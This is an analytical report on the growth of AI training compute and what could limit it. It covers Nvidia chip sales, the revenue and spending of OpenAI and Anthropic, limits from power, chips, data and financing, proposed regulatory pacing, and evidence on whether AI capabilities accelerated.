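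The timing also fits. Nvidia's quarterly sales of computing power barely grew during 2022, then more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2023. But some customers may have delayed purchases to wait for the H100, which had gone on sale only a few months before ChatGPT appeared, so part of the surge would probably have happened without ChatGPT.

Since 2024, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year. This fits the growth of spending, since Nvidia's AI sales settled at about 70 per cent growth a year and computing power per dollar grows 1.49 times a year (1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5). The sixfold growth in 2023 was a large level shift, which left the computing power sold about 2.4 times higher than steady growth of 2.5 times a year would have.

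Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs did not accelerate when chip sales did. This compute grew by a factor of 4.5 a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and by a factor of 3.9 a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4 in July 2025. Among the wider group of leading language models, training compute kept growing about fivefold a year. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, so OpenAI must have planned the run, and almost certainly secured the chips, before it knew how popular ChatGPT would be.

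ChatGPT's revenue could not have paid for the growth in chip purchases either. Nvidia's data-center compute revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after, according to Epoch AI. At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $2.1 billion. Buyers were mostly spending in the hope of later revenue from AI, or to protect their existing businesses from competitors that might use it.

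### Agent revenue in 2026

The third candidate is the boom in coding agents. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 4.7-fold in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, a rate of 7.5-fold a year. These figures somewhat overstate Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts the full price of tokens sold through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share.

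Growth has since slowed. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the next, according to the company's filing for its planned stock market listing (Williams 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*). It reached $17 billion in the third quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Revenue therefore grew about 144 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third. If it kept growing 47 per cent a quarter, it would grow 4.7-fold in a year, the same as the two companies' combined growth in 2025.

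The record for training compute less than doubled in the fourteen months from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra. If training spending had kept pace with revenue, as the simple model predicts, training compute would have grown about 11-fold a year in 2026. Todd thought that Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in compute for Mythos, but doubted that it could keep growing its runs at that rate, so the increase would be another jump rather than a new slope.

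Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown in response to its commercial success. Its bill reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, including infrastructure. Since 2023, its spending has grown about fourfold a year. The recent rise therefore looks like an acceleration, but three quarters are too few to establish a new trend.

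Some of the extra money also bought less compute per dollar than usual. Anthropic told investors that compute under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The deal gave Anthropic more compute without increasing the world's supply.

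The industry as a whole has reacted more slowly. The largest cloud companies increased their capital spending by about 70 per cent in 2025 and planned similar growth for 2026. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so capacity ordered in response to the revenue of early 2026 would mostly arrive in 2028. If agents change the slope of training compute, the change could not yet be visible in the models released so far.

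### Where the rest of the compute goes

In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024 a larger share had gone to R&D, and most of that R&D compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

Anthropic has leaned more towards research. Company projections for 2025 implied $4.1 billion of compute for R&D and $2.7 billion for serving users, according to Epoch AI, so serving users accounted for about 40 per cent of the total. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that serving customers took less than a third of an $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. The two sources may define the categories differently, but their figures give no sign that booming sales crowded out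 research.

The final training run uses a small share of OpenAI's compute. At 16-bit precision and 30 per cent utilisation, GPT-4.5's final run needed about 6 per cent of what OpenAI's end-2024 fleet could perform in a year. GPT-6 Astra's needed about the same share of a year's output from the end-2025 fleet. But GPT-6 Astra came out seven months later in its year, so the fleet had had more time to grow since the year-end count. The final run's share of the compute OpenAI had at release has therefore probably fallen.

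Final training runs used to make up a larger share of the cost of developing a model. Based mainly on GPT-3 and other models of its generation, Cottier and colleagues assumed that the whole development of a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, which would make the final run between a quarter and five sixths of the total. A company now pays for several models at once, many failed ideas, and the computation that reinforcement learning needs to generate and grade attempts.

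Researchers' use of AI makes the division harder to draw. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. The chips running those agents do the same kind of work as chips serving customers, but for research. If agents take over more of the experiments, R&D compute could grow quickly without any single run getting larger.

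Commercial success can even delay a large training run. When customers want more tokens than a company can supply, every chip it moves to training means lost sales. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from the tokens customers use rather than from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so serving fewer tokens would directly reduce its revenue. A developer in this position might prefer a smaller run, or one that makes the model cheaper to serve.

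### Does revenue drive compute, or compute revenue?

Compute and revenue have grown together so closely that their totals alone cannot show which drove the other. The table compares OpenAI's capacity with the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| End of year | OpenAI's power capacity | OpenAI's H100-equivalents | Combined annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 0.10 million | $2.1 billion |
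| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 0.39 million | $6.5 billion |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | $30 billion |

OpenAI's computing power grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025, and combined revenue grew at nearly the same rates. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes AI better. The loop's effect on compute growth depends on how strong each link is and how quickly it acts.

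For most of the period, revenue was too small to fund the compute. *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, a critical account of AI companies' finances from Where's Your Ed At, reported that Anthropic spent $1.35 billion on Amazon's cloud services in 2024, more than twice its estimated revenue of $400 million to $600 million. In 2025, Anthropic's projected compute costs of $6.8 billion were still about 50% more than its projected revenue of $4.5 billion, and investors covered the difference.

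Those investors were paying for expected revenue. In November 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was less than $9 billion a year, it announced a $50 billion plan for American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic would lease for five years. They lent another $15.2 billion to build five data centers.

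Lenders believed in Anthropic's future revenue, but most wanted larger companies to share the risk. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, agreed to cover part of any losses on $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google gave similar support for the data centers. The largest protected loan, of $24 billion, paid 5.75 per cent interest. The $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection paid 8.5 per cent, partly because those lenders were also last in line for repayment.

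Compute also creates revenue, though not always through bigger training runs. Anthropic more than tripled its annualised revenue in the first quarter of 2026, far faster than it could have added chips. The models' new ability to do useful coding work explains that jump better than extra chips do. But Anthropic then needed chips to serve its new customers, and Todd doubted that its revenue could keep growing so fast because too little compute was available.

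The order of events suggests that expectations of revenue were the main cause of long-term growth in capacity. In 2015, 2022 and late 2025, companies and investors committed money before the revenue arrived. Revenue also persuades investors to expect more, as ChatGPT's did in 2023, and pays for compute that a company can rent at short notice, as it did for Anthropic in 2026. Neither effect has yet produced a lasting increase in the growth rate of compute used in the largest training runs.

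### Has spending run ahead of earnings?

The expectations that may be driving spending could prove wrong. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending on AI in 2026 at nearly $700 billion. The research group Exponential View, in an estimate cited by You and Bye, estimated that the whole generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June. In the same month, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings.

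Developers have also promised to spend money they don't yet have. Muppidi reports in *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show* that OpenAI projected costs of about $235 billion for training and running its models through 2028. Anthropic's amended filing disclosed $895.4 billion of spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Williams points out that Anthropic will need annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending, and could struggle to pay if demand for its products is close to saturation.

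Anthropic's third-quarter results gave the pessimists some support. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and mainly blamed the price of short-term compute. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Its operating margin, adjusted for stock-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19 to 15 per cent.

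Defenders of the spending reply that customers already want more than the industry can supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. The 30 per cent rise in GPU rents earlier in the year is stronger evidence, since a glut should push rents down. But by November, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, because computing power had grown 2.6-fold and each unit of it could do about 1.8 times as much of this work.

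Comparing one year's capital spending with one year's revenue also exaggerates the gap, because data centers last for several years. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the construction cost is spread over five years, the total is about $8.5 billion a year. At that rate, the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would cost about $16 billion a year, while its annualized revenue was about $21 billion. This estimate leaves out interest and the cloud companies' profits, and OpenAI has many other expenses. But its revenue and the cost of its computing capacity were at least of similar size.

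Anthropic's finances are healthier than its headline losses suggest. Without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, it would have made an operating profit in the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. The filing supports the view that AI companies can earn money on the compute they use today, but it can't show that they will earn enough to pay for ten times as much.

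Both sides could be partly right, since existing chips may pay for themselves while the next round of orders does not. A shortage of chips in 2026 is good evidence that companies did not overbuild in 2024. It is much weaker evidence that data centers opening in 2028 will pay for themselves, because paying lenders and suppliers will by then require revenue several times higher than today's.

A fall in investment would not necessarily shrink the largest training runs straight away. The chips would still exist, and they would be cheaper to rent. Final training runs take only a few per cent of a leading company's computing capacity, so a developer that still had money could enlarge them for some time after it stopped adding chips.

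## How long can training compute keep growing at this rate?

Training compute can probably keep growing four- to fivefold a year until about 2028. Builders are already working on sites large enough for the training runs this would involve, and shortages of power, chips or data look unlikely to stop them before then. After that, growth should slow towards the rate at which the world's total AI computing power grows, now about 2.5-fold a year, unless AI brings in enough revenue to pay for a much larger buildout.

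### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Epoch AI estimated how fast three of the factors in the hardware formula for training compute grew among frontier models from 2018.

| Factor | Yearly multiple | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50 to 1.91 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | 1.36 to 1.48 |
| Length of the run | 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.71 |

More chips account for about two fifths of the growth in training compute, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Multiplied together, the three give growth of 3.6 times a year, somewhat less than the measured 4.2, because Epoch AI doesn't have all three figures for every model. Higher utilisation may have added another factor of 1.1 a year, but that estimate comes from only 22 models.

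Longer runs can't contribute forever. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a fixed date. Starting earlier gives the run more time but commits it to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of *g* a year, a run of *T* years produces effective compute in proportion to

*T* × *g*⁻ᵀ

which is largest when *T* = 1 ÷ ln *g*. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chip price-performance 1.35-fold, *g* is 4.05 and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI got the same figure from its own model, with a 90 per cent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It also estimated, from 38 large language models, that runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. At that pace they reach the limit around May 2027, though the interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

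The limit on run length is soft, because in this simple model a run of six months or a full year gives only about 6 per cent less effective compute than a run of the best length. A developer racing a competitor might stop at six months, and one short of chips might continue for a year. Faster progress in algorithms shortens the best length, which would be under six months if algorithms improved sixfold a year.

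If training runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in compute falls to about 3.6-fold (5 divided by the 1.4-fold annual growth in run length). To make up the difference, developers would have to increase the number of chips in a run about 3.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, assuming chips keep getting faster at the same rate. They could build larger clusters sooner or spread a run over several sites. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Google and OpenAI had already used several clusters for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. The compute used in the largest known run has grown only 3.6- to 4-fold a year since GPT-3, and without longer runs that growth would fall to between 2.6- and 2.9-fold.

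### Power, chips and data

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) is the most detailed estimate of the physical limits. It concluded that training compute could probably keep growing fourfold a year through the end of the decade, which would produce a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by then.

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
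| Power across linked sites in the United States | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Training compute would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030. Fivefold annual growth would bring it to nearly 10³⁰, above the study's estimate of what a single campus could power.

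Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Its estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on a cluster of 16,000 H100 chips that needed 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the work done per watt, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed 24-fold, to about 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI later gave a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts.

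In November 2026, the largest AI site was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1 gigawatt for computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The largest under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 gigawatts by mid-2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, it would reach about 3.6 gigawatts by mid-2028. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a project not yet begun is unlikely to close that gap. Single sites are therefore falling behind the trend, and the largest training runs may increasingly need several linked sites.

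Total power for AI has grown faster than the 2024 study assumed when it projected that North American AI data centers would expand by 47 per cent a year, from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 in 2030. Epoch AI now tracks 99 sites with a combined 20.4 gigawatts, or roughly 14 to 17 without cooling and other overhead. That suggests growth of 70 to 80 per cent a year, though the two counts don't cover quite the same sites. The grid remains slow to expand. A transmission line takes about ten years, a new power plant waits about five years for a grid connection, and transformers can take two years to arrive. But developers can build their own gas or solar plants in under two years, and the 2024 study estimated that by 2030 power would add only about 40 per cent to the cost of the chips.

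The outlook for chips has improved even more. By the study's calculation, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million by the end of 2025. Even if this total grew only 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 100 million in late 2027.

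In 2024 the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into a finished chip. Epoch AI expected these to limit growth in the number of AI chips to between 30 and 100 per cent a year. Output can still jump. The total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by 65 per cent, and the rest of the increase came from better chips.

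Data could start to limit the growth of training compute near the end of the decade. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web holds around 500 trillion after removing duplicates, or roughly 30 times as many. The usual rule is that model size and data should grow together. Using 30 times as much data would therefore mean 30 times as many parameters and 900 times as much compute, which allows a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Fivefold yearly growth from GPT-6 Astra would reach that size in mid-2029.

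Images, video and audio might triple the supply of training data, and models can generate data for one another. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, put more weight on reinforcement learning, because the model's own attempts at tasks serve as training data. This makes a shortage of human text less of a limit on compute, but it doesn't guarantee that the extra compute will be useful. *Slowdown After 2028* cites signs that such training may mostly bring out abilities the model already had from pretraining. If so, larger runs could stop being worthwhile while developers are still able to do them.

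The last row of the table gives the limit set by time. Each training step has to wait for the previous one. Developers can process more text per step, but beyond some point this stops helping. The resulting limit is at least 3,000 times GPT-6 Astra's compute, too high to constrain training this decade.

### Construction time

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* made a different argument for an early slowdown: larger projects take longer to finish, so investors have to wait longer to learn whether they pay off.

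| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

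Epoch AI expected investors to scale up about tenfold at a time, checking the returns before each new commitment, although an investor sure of the returns could order a thousandfold increase at once. If each tenfold step also adds a year to the lead time, the commitments come further and further apart. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

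The size of the delay is a rough guess. Elsewhere in the same article, Epoch AI uses eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and says the true figure could be four months. It also applies the argument to a company's whole stock of compute. It says training runs could keep growing fivefold for another one or two years if developers gave them a larger share of that stock.

So far, the evidence from 2026 mostly goes against this forecast. OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Lenders financed much of Anthropic's expansion before its revenue surged, whereas the argument requires them to wait for returns. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data center in late 2029 or 2030, but its later survey of large sites projects that Hyperion will reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

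If Meta used all of Hyperion for nine months, at 16-bit precision and 30 per cent utilisation, it could complete a training run of about 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by October 2028. The faster trend, fivefold growth from GPT-6 Astra, would reach 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then. So this one planned site could almost keep up with that trend for two more years, if Meta were willing to use it for nothing else.

Longer lead times could still slow growth later. Epoch AI's figure of about two years for a gigawatt site counts from the start of construction, as shown by satellite images or permits. It excludes time spent finding land, arranging power, raising money and expanding chip factories. Epoch AI estimates that new chip factories, the slowest projects in the table, become necessary only when a developer invests about $300 billion in compute.

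### Money

The five largest cloud companies together can no longer pay for the buildout from the cash their operations generate. Epoch AI found that their capital spending had grown about 70 per cent a year since 2023, while their operating cash grew 23 per cent. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that spending began to exceed operating cash in the second quarter of 2026, slightly earlier than Epoch AI had projected. On the same trends, Oracle had already reached that point, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028.

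If spending slowed to the growth rate of cash, 1.23-fold a year, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter would grow about 1.8-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold now. This assumes that computing power per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year.

Borrowing can postpone this. All five companies are still profitable, and Wall Street's forecast of their AI capital spending for the year rose from about $485 billion in January 2026 to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's loans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The lenders and Broadcom described their $35 billion chip deal as the start of a programme for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At $38 billion a gigawatt, that would cost about $760 billion.

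A programme of that size is still only planned, however, and most of the money has yet to be raised. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, it estimates that repeating this decade's increase in pretraining compute would take until about 2050.

### When leading developers run out of headroom

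Leading developers have been able to increase their compute faster than the chip industry has increased its output because they started with a small share of that output. In May 2026, Epoch AI worked out how long that could continue.

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 per cent of the compute in operation. Much of the rest served Google's cloud customers or did other work, such as running the systems that choose posts and advertisements on Meta's platforms.

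Suppose the two companies have 20 per cent of the world's compute and keep growing fourfold a year while the world's stock grows threefold. After *t* years their share is

20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the largest training runs' share of the world's AI compute doubles in 2.4 years and passes 80 per cent just before the end of the fifth year. From then on, the runs can grow only about as fast as the world's total. For them to keep growing fourfold a year, the total would have to do the same. Since a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, the industry would need to spend 4 ÷ 1.49, or about 2.7, times as much every year. AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1 per cent of world output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth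 is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

The five-year figure is illustrative and probably too high. In November, Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate the two companies would reach 80 per cent in a little over three years. They must also compete for the remaining compute with Google, Meta and xAI, which have their own frontier models. If these five already hold 45 per cent and all grow fourfold a year, they reach 80 per cent in two years. The headroom could therefore run out between about 2028 and 2031.

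Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop when that happens. Even if the industry stopped increasing its spending, it would keep adding chips, and the chips would keep improving. But leading developers would lose the advantage that has let them grow faster than everyone else.

Companies can also make training runs larger by using a greater share of their existing computing capacity. GPT-6 Astra's final run needed about 6 per cent of the computing that OpenAI's end-2025 fleet could do in a year. A run that occupied half the fleet for nine months would use 37.5 per cent, about six times as much. If growth in OpenAI's capacity slowed to 2.5-fold a year, its runs could still grow fivefold a year for about two and a half years before reaching that share.

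If a company took half its chips away from other work for nine months, it would run fewer experiments and have fewer chips for customers. Axios reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's paying users were already running into usage limits and outages because the company lacked capacity. A company in that position would need a strong reason to divert so many chips.

### Earlier predictions of an end

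Researchers have predicted an end to the growth of training compute before. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated when the tenfold yearly growth that OpenAI had just reported would become unaffordable. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and calculated that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He estimated that a private company might spend at most $20 billion, based on the research budgets of Amazon and Google, and that the US government might spend $200 billion, or 1 per cent of GDP, roughly the share it devoted to the Manhattan Project. Companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in five to six, though much cheaper specialised chips could extend the limit to ten years.

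Carey was right that tenfold growth could not last. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had been less cautious, telling a congressional committee that he expected it to continue for five more years. Five years at that pace would have multiplied compute about 145,000-fold, whereas GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 130 times OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero. According to Epoch AI's best fit, however, growth had already slowed when Carey wrote, and GPT-4's final run cost far less than $20 billion, so money did not stop the trend. Carey had presented the figures as upper limits, and they held.

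Lohn and Musser repeated the exercise in 2022 with more constraints. They calculated that, at constant prices, the old trend would make the largest model cost more than the entire US economy produces in a year by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, this would happen only 11 months later. By the end of 2025, training one model would take every AI chip in every data center three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already, and that growth would "slow rather than end abruptly".

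That was correct for tenfold growth, but Lohn and Musser were too pessimistic about what would follow. They expected researchers to rely less on compute and more on better algorithms and specialised applications, but compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year. They also called communication between processors arguably the main obstacle to larger models, when one of the largest ran on 4,480 GPUs. Three years later, xAI trained Grok 3 on a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs.

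Both predictions show that we learn little about the next growth rate by ruling out one, and that an argument from cost depends heavily on the assumed ceiling. Carey's $20 billion ceiling looked generous in 2018, but the largest cloud companies now spend more than that every two weeks. If GPT-6 Astra cost about $1.8 billion and costs keep rising 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year, the largest run would reach Carey's $200 billion ceiling between 2030 and 2032. The $200 billion ceiling is a better guide than the $20 billion one because it is based on a share of national output that a country has actually spent.

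### Deliberate limits

Governments and developers could also slow the growth on purpose. *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation among the most credible reasons compute might depart from its trend, along with a loss of investor confidence and shortages of chips or energy.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules for leading developers, including outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The wait alone would probably delay training runs without changing the slope of training compute, because companies could keep buying chips during it and then start a larger run. If the wait did stop all growth for three months after every 12 months of normal progress, fivefold yearly growth would fall to about 3.6-fold.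 The power to block training could matter much more, depending on how often a government used it.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a more direct restriction that month. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* in The Next Web, developers would agree on limits to AI's abilities and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as the measure. A fixed limit on perplexity would become a tighter limit on pretraining compute every year, because better algorithms reach the same perplexity with less compute. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that such a measure would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, so total training compute might keep growing.

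The proposed limits may have some effect, mainly because the companies they would restrict are asking for them. They would also be easier to enforce than limits on most software, because the largest training runs need sites that are visible in satellite images. But none of the proposals is law, and Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios's *AI leaders beg* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Developers have also signed contracts for years of computing capacity, which they must pay for whether or not they use it for training.

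A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Those companies had been renting chips abroad that they could not import.

The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Domestic chips can only partly make up for the loss. *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. But the largest known training runs all belong to American companies, so the rule should barely affect the frontier trend. It might even help American developers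 a little, if data centers abroad rent them the freed chips. The rule could have more effect on the trend for all notable models, since many of them are Chinese.

Policy could also make compute grow faster. According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, a national project that pooled American computing resources could make a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP possible by the end of 2027 instead of the end of the decade. Each year it would cost a smaller share of US output than NASA did during the Apollo programme. That date is now only a year away, too soon for a project that has not begun, but pooling would still give one developer chips that are now split among several.

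## Does AI capability speed up and slow down with compute?

AI capability speeds up and slows down only loosely with training compute. The best models' scores on a broad index of abilities began rising almost twice as fast in 2024, and the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began falling about seven times as fast in early 2026. The growth of the largest training runs didn't speed up either time. Training compute still predicts much of the gain from enlarging a model and changing nothing else, but recent progress has depended heavily on changes in training methods.

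### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI found that the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about 90 per cent faster from April 2024 than in the two years before. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The record rose from 127 in April 2024, held by GPT-4 Turbo, to 154 in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro was released. A forecast based on the old slope would have put the record at about 141 by November 2025, a score that OpenAI's o1 had passed eleven months earlier.

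Growth in the largest training runs, by contrast, slowed slightly after GPT-4. Compute and ability are also only loosely linked across individual models. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with about ten times GPT-4's compute, but it scored 137, five points less than o1 had scored two months before. Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 140 in July 2025 and xAI's Grok 3 scored 139, although Kimi K2 used less than a hundredth of Grok 3's estimated training compute. The intervals around those two scores overlap, so the models may be equally capable, but a hundredfold difference in compute should have produced a clear gap if compute were the main influence.

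### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the acceleration more carefully in April 2026, using four measures of ability.

| Measure | What it covers | Acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks, with models since March 2022 | Yes |
| METR's time horizon, on a log scale | The length of software task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time | Yes |
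| Combined mathematics index | Several benchmarks, from competition problems to FrontierMath | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Coding problems with five attempts and no outside tools | No |

Epoch AI built the last two indexes with a formula from educational testing. It gives the chance that a model of ability *θ* answers a question correctly:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. On a given question, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. "Steady progress" therefore means a steady rise in these units, and the same results could show faster or slower progress on a different scale.

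Epoch AI compared eight curves for each measure. The simplest was a straight line. The second used two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The third used a kinked line if the BIC favored one. The other five curved upwards by increasing amounts, ending with a hyperbola.

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later models. For ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors on later ones. It then added the next model to the data and repeated the process. The main score was the typical error on models released within six months after the cut-off. This method penalises flexible curves that fit past noise, because they usually predict badly. Epoch AI also tried four ways of selecting the data, and the broad conclusions held in all of them.

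The two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted best on the three measures that showed an acceleration. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Progress at the frontier sped up when reasoning models overtook the others. Several of the upward curves predicted almost as well, so the study can't give a precise growth rate. It also can't isolate the cause, because developers scaled up reinforcement learning and let models use more computation per answer at about the same time.

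A straight line, with no acceleration, fitted the WeirdML V2 scores best. Epoch AI suggested that this was because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at the kind of coding the benchmark tests, which allows few attempts and no tools. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could easily go undetected. The three measures on which progress sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward correct ones. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to grade.

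Growth in time horizons is also an imperfect measure of growth in ability. Epoch AI's separate analysis found that time horizons began growing 40 per cent faster in October 2024. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in horizons between 2 and 30 minutes may have required little extra ability.

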